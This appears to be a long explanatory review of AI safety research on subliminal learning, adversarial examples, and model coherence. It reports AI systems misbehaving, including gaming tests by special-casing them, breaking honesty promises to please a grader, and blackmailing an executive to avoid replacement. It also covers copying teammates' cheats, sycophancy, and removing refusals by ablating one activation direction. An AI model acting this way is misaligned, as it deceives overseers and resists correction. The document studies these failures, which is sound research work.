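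This effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began from the same starting weights. This pattern suggests that the filters didn't just miss a subtle hint about owls or violence, because a hint in the text should work on any capable model.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why the starting weights matter, and a model with two parameters, u and v, is enough to show the idea. Both parameters start at zero, and the model computes two things:

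trait score = u + v

number output = 2u − v

Training the teacher to have the trait raises u and v equally, say to 0.1 each. Its trait score becomes 0.2, and its number output rises from 0 to 0.1. The student starts from zero and is trained only to output 0.1. Since u has twice the effect of v on this output, and in the opposite direction, gradient descent raises u twice as fast as it lowers v. It stops at u = 0.04 and v = −0.02. The student's trait score is then 0.02, so it has acquired a little of the trait by learning to output an unrelated number.

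A short calculation shows why the student moves towards the teacher's trait rather than away from it. Let g be the direction in parameter space that raises the trait score fastest, and m the direction that raises the number output fastest. The teacher's step along g changes its number output in proportion to g · m. The student then moves along m by an amount proportional to that change, so its trait score changes in proportion to (g · m)². A square can't be negative, so the student's trait score never falls, and it stays the same only if g and m are at right angles.

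The argument fails if the two models use their parameters differently. If the student's trait score were v − u, learning the same number would lower it to −0.06. In a large network, the starting weights determine what a small change to each parameter does, so the teacher and student need to start with matching weights. The theorem covers only one small training step. Fine-tuning takes many, and the theorem doesn't predict how strong the trait will be at the end. In open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, preferences for some animals didn't pass to the student, and Cloud and colleagues don't know why.

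The effect isn't limited to language models. In one experiment, researchers gave a small image network (the teacher) extra outputs unrelated to recognising digits, then trained a student network to copy only those outputs on random inputs. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits with high accuracy, provided its starting weights matched the teacher's. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can also pass to a student through the scores another model gives it. This looks less dependable, since in one variant the trait moved in the scoring model's direction in only six of eight pairs of runs.

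### When training rewards a score

The models discussed so far learned by imitating examples. In reinforcement learning, a model instead attempts a task, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be another model or a program that runs tests on code. Models sometimes reward hack, which means getting a high score by cheating, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the tests.

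Training that teaches a model to hack rewards can lead to other misbehaviour, much as training on insecure code can. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, among others, as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models more misaligned on prompts unlike those in training. The paper's explanation is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists deception, cyberattacks and sabotage of research among the behaviours to which hacking might generalise.

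Inoculation prompting is one partial remedy. Developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so hacking no longer means defying the user. This resembles the control set in which users asked for insecure code. Højmark and colleagues say the model can still generalise in undesirable ways.

Penalising the hacks a monitor detects is riskier, because the model may learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues instead confined what the model learned from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, and deleted those parameters after training. This could also prevent hacks the monitor had missed, presumably because detected and missed hacks relied on the same changes to the model. They tested this method only on small models with simple monitors.

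Good behaviour can generalise broadly as well. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not covered.

### Does the model follow the task or the grader?

A model that wants to please its grader is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style while users prefer the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a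 copy uses the style, the measure is:

gap = R(grader likes it, users don't) − R(users like it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents give users the opposite preference because, in early trials, they gave only one party's preference and models often assumed that other parties shared it. A model could therefore follow the grader's taste in order to please the user. To check the improved method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

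They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

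The late version already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before reading any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. They revealed that its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader would reward. Training for reward hacking strengthened this dependence in another model, gpt-oss-120b, where the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

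It isn't clear how general this is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with versions published from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. The o3 results come from a single training run, so the amount or type of reinforcement learning may matter a great deal.

There is also some internal evidence. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, to study its model Claude Fable 5. It found that the model internally distinguished tasks that were easy to hack from those that were harder to hack, and that this distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The representation therefore contributed to the model's scores, much as the persona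 directions contribute to malicious answers.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Researchers have begun to model which habits reinforcement learning strengthens. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a separate toy model to examine when training favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns high reward without such reasoning. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

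Adding environments to training limits how often a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward, but it doesn't limit a general strategy in the same way. Suppose a run consists of 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward on at most 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that limit falls to 10. Working out what the grader rewards could help on all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

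In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominate even if it is rare at first. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes. A plot of the variety needed against the initial frequency of this reasoning is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

But doing the task honestly is also a general strategy, and variety favours it for the same reason. The outcome should depend on how common each strategy is at the start and how often the graders make mistakes. An accurate grader rewards both equally, but a flawed one gives more reward to a model that caters to its flaws. The graders' errors would therefore be an important part of the training data, even though nobody wrote them as examples.

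### Looking for causes in the training data

Finding the feature behind a behaviour doesn't explain how training produced that feature. An investigator might find a toxic persona in the student that learned from filtered numbers, then read every sequence in its training set without finding a reason for it. Another model may not spot the reason either. When Cloud and colleagues put the owl teacher's data in the small GPT-4.1 model's prompt instead of fine-tuning on it, the model's preference for owls didn't increase.

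The cause lies partly outside the dataset. The same numbers would probably have had no effect on a student with different starting weights, and the same insecure code did little harm when users had asked for it. Searching the training data for examples that resemble the bad behaviour can therefore miss the examples that caused it. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to look at where models and their data came from, as well as how the models behave. An investigator who has the model from before fine-tuning can also compare its activations with those of the fine-tuned model to see which features grew stronger, without guessing which data were responsible.

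## How do models behave under adversarial or unusual pressure?

Some inputs make a model fail in ways that ordinary tests would almost never reveal. The clearest cases are adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person would still classify them correctly, but the model gets them wrong. Researchers have studied these most closely in image classifiers, where an attack is a list of changes to pixels.

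### Small changes that add up

A single linear unit, which just adds up its weighted inputs, is enough to show how tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the output as much as possible, the attacker increases every input with a positive weight and decreases every input with a negative one, so that all the changes push the same way:

shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × n × m

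Here n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. With 1,000 inputs, ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the output shifts by 1, although no input changes by more than 0.01. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the output by only about 0.03 if every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so an attacker could shift the output far more.

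Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, even though they contain non-linear functions. Their attack uses backpropagation to calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error, then changes every value by a small amount, ε, in that direction. In their best-known demonstration, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence before the attack and "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent afterwards, according to a caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. The two photographs look identical to a person because ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. Such attacks can also work on printed images. OpenAI described a classifier that mistook a washer for a safe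 after someone printed the altered image and photographed it with a phone.

The frequent success of a single step is good evidence for near-linearity. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that one such step also produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights, so a network can be vulnerable without having learned anything.

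*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and bend at the borders between them. In the paper's tests, a photograph and its adversarial version lay in different regions, although they should lie in the same one if the linear explanation were strictly true. The networks also bent more often along the attack's direction than along random ones. This rules out exact linearity between the two images, but a network can bend slightly at many borders and still be close enough to linear for the attack to work.

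### Patterns that people cannot see

Near-linearity explains why small changes can have large effects, but not what the network responds to in those changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that many of them alter patterns that really do predict the label but that people can't see. Classifiers learn whatever predicts the label, so they can use a faint texture as readily as a tail or ears. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features because a small change to the image can reverse what they indicate.

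To test this, they built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each image in CIFAR-10, they chose a wrong class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled it accordingly. In one version, every class had a fixed substitute, so all the cats might be labelled "dog" and all the dogs "horse". A new network that learned the visible shapes from this set would call an ordinary cat a dog and get nearly every test image wrong. But the network they trained classified 43.7 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When they chose the wrong classes at random, so that the visible shapes predicted nothing, accuracy was 63.3 per cent. Training on the original images gave 95.3 per cent.

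The only useful information in the altered images was in changes that people can barely see, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs. This would explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same patterns. To support this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the original network.

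Later papers dispute what these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter test, under which a pattern is as useful as an ordinary image feature only if a network can also learn good general representations from it alone. Some attacks do not depend on such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Nakkiran, constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights.

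If Ilyas and colleagues are even partly right, an explanation that mentions only ears and tails will make sense to people but leave out much of what the classifier uses. They conclude that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model while the model relies on patterns that people can't make sense of, so the problem would have to be addressed during training.

### Interference between overlapping features

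A third explanation starts from the superposition hypothesis, on which features have overlapping directions. When a network reads off feature j, it gets that feature's own activation plus a little of every other active feature:

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.02 with the directions of 100 other features. On an ordinary image only a few of those features are active, so the interference is negligible. An attacker who raises all 100 activations by 0.5 adds 100 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1 to the "cat" reading without putting anything like a cat in the picture. The arithmetic is the same as for the linear unit, but here it also predicts which small changes an attack will combine.

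*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested that prediction in small networks trained on an artificial task. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence. The networks had to compress this evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. Attacks found by trial closely matched those calculated from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the overlaps disappeared and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Attacks also transferred between networks in 98 per cent of cases when the data had forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way, and in 5 per cent when the arrangements varied.

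The results for real images are weaker. An attack that made a classifier mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", roughly as the overlaps between classes predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 for CIFAR-10 classifiers with two dimensions before the final scores, but 0.16 for those with ten dimensions for the ten classes. Attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimension classifiers, so overlap between the final class directions can't explain every network's vulnerability. Interference in earlier layers might still matter, but the main experiments didn't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

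Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks, they found that more superposition made attacks more damaging, and that training a network to resist attacks reduced its superposition. They couldn't vary superposition directly in a real image network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on networks with different amounts of resistance. The activations of the more resistant networks were easier to reconstruct from a few features, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the network's last stage, adversarial images also activated 2.8 times as many of these features as ordinary images did, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features at once.

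The three explanations are compatible. A nearly linear network lets small changes to the input add up, and both faint patterns in the data and overlapping features can determine which changes matter. How much each explanation contributes probably varies between networks and attacks.

The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. In an early test by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, it cut the error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, though the network remained highly confident in its mistakes. Adversarial training was still the dominant defence in 2025, according to Gorton and Lewis, but it takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and researchers can still produce adversarial examples reliably. It may also help interpretability, since adversarially trained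 networks tend to have neurons that people find easier to understand. If superposition causes both the vulnerability and the unreadable neurons, robustness and interpretability researchers are partly working on the same problem.

### Where safety training runs out

With a language model, an attacker changes the words of a prompt instead of the pixels of an image. Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for help with serious crimes, but users have found many ways to get answers anyway.

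One general reason is that a model learns to handle many languages, formats and kinds of conversation from an enormous range of text, but the safety examples that teach it to refuse cover only some of these. It may therefore be able to answer a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. This is another case of underspecification, because many different rules for refusing would fit the safety examples equally well.

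Another reason is that training rewards aims that can conflict. An assistant should follow instructions, stay in a role the user has set, and avoid causing harm. Most requests allow it to do all three. An attacker looks for a prompt in which following the instructions leads towards a harmful answer, and training may not have settled which aim should take priority.

Safety training also doesn't necessarily remove a model's ability to give harmful answers. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals entirely by removing a single direction from a model's activations. If refusal depends on such a small part of the computation, an input that keeps this direction inactive could have a similar effect.

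### Threats, conflicting goals and a direction for desperation

A model's situation can also put it under pressure, even when no one has designed a prompt to trick it. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues had language models act as agents in simulated companies, where they could read and send email. Some models learned that they were about to be replaced, and others received goals that conflicted with the company's. Models from every developer in the study sometimes resorted to blackmail. Lynch and colleagues called this behaviour agentic misalignment.

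Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used a version of this test to study what happens inside a model under pressure. They looked for representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such representations would help a model predict text, because a desperate character in a story acts differently from a calm one. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote short stories in which a character felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The team averaged the residual stream over each emotion's stories, leaving out the first 49 tokens of each story because the emotion might not be apparent yet. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions, much as other teams had compared averages to find malicious directions.

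They also removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text, to filter out differences unrelated to emotion. Across a large set of other documents, each resulting vector was most active in passages that expressed its emotion. The vectors also responded to the meaning of a message, not just its words. When a message mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the number of milligrams from a safe dose to a dangerous one changed the vectors' activity.

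In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant called Alex. It learns from company emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The team used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the finished model recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Without steering, the earlier version blackmailed Kyle in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, scaled to one twentieth of the typical size of the residual stream, raised the rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. Adding the same amount of the "calm" vector also lowered the rate to zero, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66 per cent.

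Steering shows only that a direction can change behaviour. To test whether it normally does, the team ran six variants of the scenario 50 times each without steering. The "desperate" vector tended to be more active in the variants that led to more blackmail, even before the model began its reply. The correlation was imperfect and based on only six variants, but together with the steering result it makes it likely that this representation contributes to blackmail in unsteered runs too.

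Other vectors had less predictable effects. Adding a little of the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, but adding a lot made it less common, because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, apparently by removing the model's hesitation. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced it, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant.

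The same vectors affect how a model responds when a user insists on something false or objects to its answer. The team scored replies for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made replies more sycophantic, and subtracting them made replies harsher. In one example, a user claimed to be able to paint future events. Without steering, the model politely disagreed and suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness as a test. With the "loving" vector added strongly, it called the paintings "a profound gift". Adding "calm" therefore involves a safety trade-off, since it reduced blackmail but made the model more likely to give in to users.

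### Pressure that leaves no trace in the text

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to add up a list of 100,000 numbers faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in the tests were evenly spaced, so a program could pass by checking the first few and applying a formula, but such a program would give wrong answers on other lists. Without steering, the model cheated in this way 30 per cent of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 100 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Across all seven tasks, the rate rose from about 5 per cent with the most subtracted to about 70 per cent with the most added.

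Subtracting the "calm" vector also increased cheating, and the model's writing included emotional outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" vector during the list task increased cheating with no clear sign of emotion in the text. The model's reasoning read like that of a composed programmer finding a clever shortcut, even though the added vector had made the shortcut more likely.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

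Companies increasingly use language models in teams of agents that read and build on each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how some agents' conduct affects others, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

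Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw a cheat that the check had accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Both groups had the same model weights and the same rule against cheating.

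One explanation is that the label works as permission. Among agents that had seen nobody else's work, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. Another explanation is that the record shows agents a method that works. This probably matters too, because most agents copied a cheat even when the automatic check had labelled it "rejected". When an AI reviewer judged the code instead, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

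Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe trained to detect a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is having explicit permission, the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The difference fits the idea of permission, but the uncertainty ranges overlap considerably, and the model is much weaker than those used in most of the experiments.

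The habit of cheating persisted within a conversation. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference almost vanished. The agents' parameters had not changed, only the contents of their prompts.

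In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating, but were much less effective after the automatic check had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with smaller groups, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat was labelled "accepted", compared with 20 per cent if it had no label.

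Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another team's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a ranking of models from one experiment may not hold in another. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. How often models copy cheats in real teams is unknown.

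### What ordinary behaviour leaves out

A small example shows how an accurate explanation of calm behaviour can omit a mechanism that matters only under pressure. Suppose that a model cheats whenever the following score is above zero, where d is the activity of a direction such as "desperate":

score = −2 + max(0, d − 3)

In ordinary use, d stays below 3, so the second term is zero and the score is always −2. An investigator who removed the second term would see no change in any answer and could reasonably conclude that it does nothing. But if an impossible task raises d to 6, the score becomes 1 and the model cheats.

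The "desperate" vector also became active in an ordinary coding session, when Claude had used up much of its token allowance. An investigator could therefore have found the vector without any threats or blackmail, but wouldn't have learned from that session alone that the vector could more than triple the rate of blackmail.

Researchers can search for such mechanisms instead of waiting for them to appear, and access to a model's internals makes this much easier. Backpropagation can find a damaging change to a photograph in one step, whereas random noise would almost never produce it. Steering lets researchers strongly activate a direction and observe the effect, without having to think of a situation that would activate it. Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to discover that less nervousness led to more blackmail, which few people would have thought to test.

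This reply is largely right, but a search covers only what researchers decide to vary. The emotion study began with a list of English words, so it could have missed a direction that no familiar word describes. Vaid's agents would have looked honest in any search that tested them one at a time. Steering can also put a model into states that no real prompt produces, so the resulting behaviour may never occur in use. Barez and colleagues warn that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, does not reliably catch sophisticated failures such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

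Developers can combine searching before release with monitoring the model afterwards. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest tracking vectors such as "desperate" while a model is working, and checking its outputs more carefully when these vectors become unusually active. This doesn't require anyone to predict which situations will put the model under pressure, and it might have caught the composed-looking cheating that left no sign in the text. However, researchers must already have found the right vector.

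## Do models behave coherently, and does that make them easier to read?

A model's behaviour is coherent to the extent that one consistent set of beliefs and preferences fits it. Researchers have tested whether a model's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes, whether it makes the same mistakes each time it repeats a task, and whether it keeps the same character from one conversation to the next. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A program that always picks the first option on a list makes the same mistakes every time, but its choices don't fit a single ranking of outcomes. An assistant can stay polite and cautious through a hundred conversations and still rank two outcomes differently in a school essay than in a Reddit post.

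### Fitting one ranking to thousands of choices

Economists describe consistent choices with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The chooser always picks the outcome with the higher number. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, usually ten times per order.

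Models don't always give the same answer, so the team gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these numbers to the choices:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ turns a number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) = 0.84. If the parrot has a mean of 1, another outcome has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time. There are 124,750 pairs of outcomes and only 1,000 numbers to fit, so a good fit isn't guaranteed. If a model chose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of means could match its choices.

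The formula predicted choices better for more capable models, and such circles made up less than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. Probes could also predict an outcome's fitted utility from the model's activations, and did so more accurately in larger models. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have developed value systems that nobody designed.

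Their most disturbing results are exchange rates. For each good, such as lives saved in one country, they fitted a curve giving the utility of N units:

U(N) = a ln N + b

They then calculated which quantities of two goods have equal utility. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan. These exchange rates are more fragile than the rankings, because converting logarithmic utilities back into quantities magnifies small differences. If two goods have the same a, their exchange rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b) / a. With a = 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives an exchange rate of 10, and a difference of 0.8 gives about 5.

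### Changing the question

When asked to choose between two outcomes, even capable models sometimes answer "A" whichever outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, since a model with no preference still has to pick an answer. They support this by showing that averaging over both orders makes the fitted formula considerably more accurate. The interpretation is plausible, but the fitted utilities then describe an average over two prompts, while a user sends only one.

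Wording can matter as much as order. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) revisits an earlier study of the trolley dilemma, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of several. The earlier prompt asked "Should I pull the lever?", named the dilemma and always offered "Yes or No" in that order. With a prompt that avoided these problems, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100 per cent of the time, as the reasoning models did, so the apparent moral difference between the models had come from the prompt.

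Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same across seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors and long stretches of irrelevant software logs. But none of these changes gave the models a different task.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two contexts, but 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where that death could occur. It did so for two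 regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

The exchange rates moved more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of this comes from dividing one utility by another, a problem that doesn't affect the changes in rank. The team fixed the utility of "no change" at zero, so an outcome that matters little has a utility near zero. When that utility is the divisor, a shift from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the rate.

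Earlier studies used a prompt with no task. Its rankings differed from the rest more than those of any other context except Reddit, so it was not a neutral average of the others. Trhlik and colleagues did not test whether a context changes the model's preferences or only its prediction of what readers expect. Either way, an accurate account of the model's values would have to include the context.

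### Does more of a good thing win more often?

Philosophers object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether it extends to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from Mazeika's list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. They kept 100 ladders whose order another model had confirmed, and compared every step with 30 unrelated statements. If a model chooses step 4 over some statement half the time, it should choose step 5 at least as often.

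On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of these seven-step sequences never went down. The models could tell which version was stronger, picking it 97.3 per cent of the time when they compared two steps directly. The test is strict, because one dip fails the whole sequence. If each of a sequence's six upward moves were in the right order 91.7 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the score would be 0.917⁶, or about 59.5 per cent. The models may therefore have been right about most individual moves.

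The test is also too lenient in that a sequence that never changes passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent with reasoning, but its curves were notably flat. Only 58 per cent of its sequences had a statistically reliable upward trend, compared with an average of 77.2 per cent. Some of its apparent coherence may come from choices that didn't depend on the ladder.

Ajayi and colleagues found no clear improvement in coherence with model size. The middle-sized version of GPT-5.4 scored higher than the largest, both with reasoning and without. This is compatible with Mazeika's result, which covers a much wider range of ability, down to models with about a billion parameters or fewer. But among models that are already capable, size is a poor guide to coherence. Switching reasoning on raised the scores of all three versions of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points. Scores were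 lowest for statements about religion and personal freedom, where people disagree and the training text is presumably inconsistent as well.

### Preferences that don't motivate

A model's ranking of outcomes could be perfectly consistent and still have no effect outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models that predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

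Judges who could not see the prompts preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. An explicit appeal for effort did improve the work, and judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. Work that would fund something plainly harmful was worse, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work that would fund nothing. These two results make it unlikely that the tasks or the judges were too insensitive to show a difference.

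One possible explanation is that choosing between two outcomes and writing a good essay rely on different computations, and the fitted utility affects only the first. The probes don't settle this, because they can show that activations contain information about a ranking, but not that the model uses it when writing an essay.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A model that fails may go wrong in the same way every time or in a different way on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference by splitting a model's error into two parts:

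error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 12 four times, so its bias is 2, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 4. Another model answers 8, 12, 8, 12. Its average is 10, so its bias is 0, but its variance and mean squared error are both 4. Error-incoherence is 0 for the consistent model and 1 for the erratic one.

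Statisticians usually calculate bias and variance by training a model many times, as McCoy's team did with BERT. Hägele and colleagues instead kept one trained model fixed and varied the random choice of tokens. On some tests, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. They collected at least 30 answers to each question.

For multiple-choice questions, their main text measures error with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, instead of squared error. Suppose a question has two options and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on one attempt and 0.1 on the next. The method multiplies the two probabilities for each option, takes the square root and rescales, giving an average of 0.5. The bias term is the error of that average, −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The variance term is the mean divergence of the attempts from that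 average, 0.51. They sum to 1.20, the model's average error, so its error-incoherence is 0.51 / 1.20, or about 0.42.

The clearest finding is that errors were more inconsistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held across science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

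A small chance of going off course at each step would produce this pattern. If that chance is 1 per cent, a model has a 63 per cent chance of going off course at least once in 100 steps. But the paper doesn't test what causes the pattern, and an attempt may also run long because something has already gone wrong.

In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate in both cases, so a more accurate model can have higher error-incoherence. For example, if the correct answer is 10, a model that answers 12 every time scores 0, while a much more accurate one that alternates between 9.9 and 10.1 scores 1.

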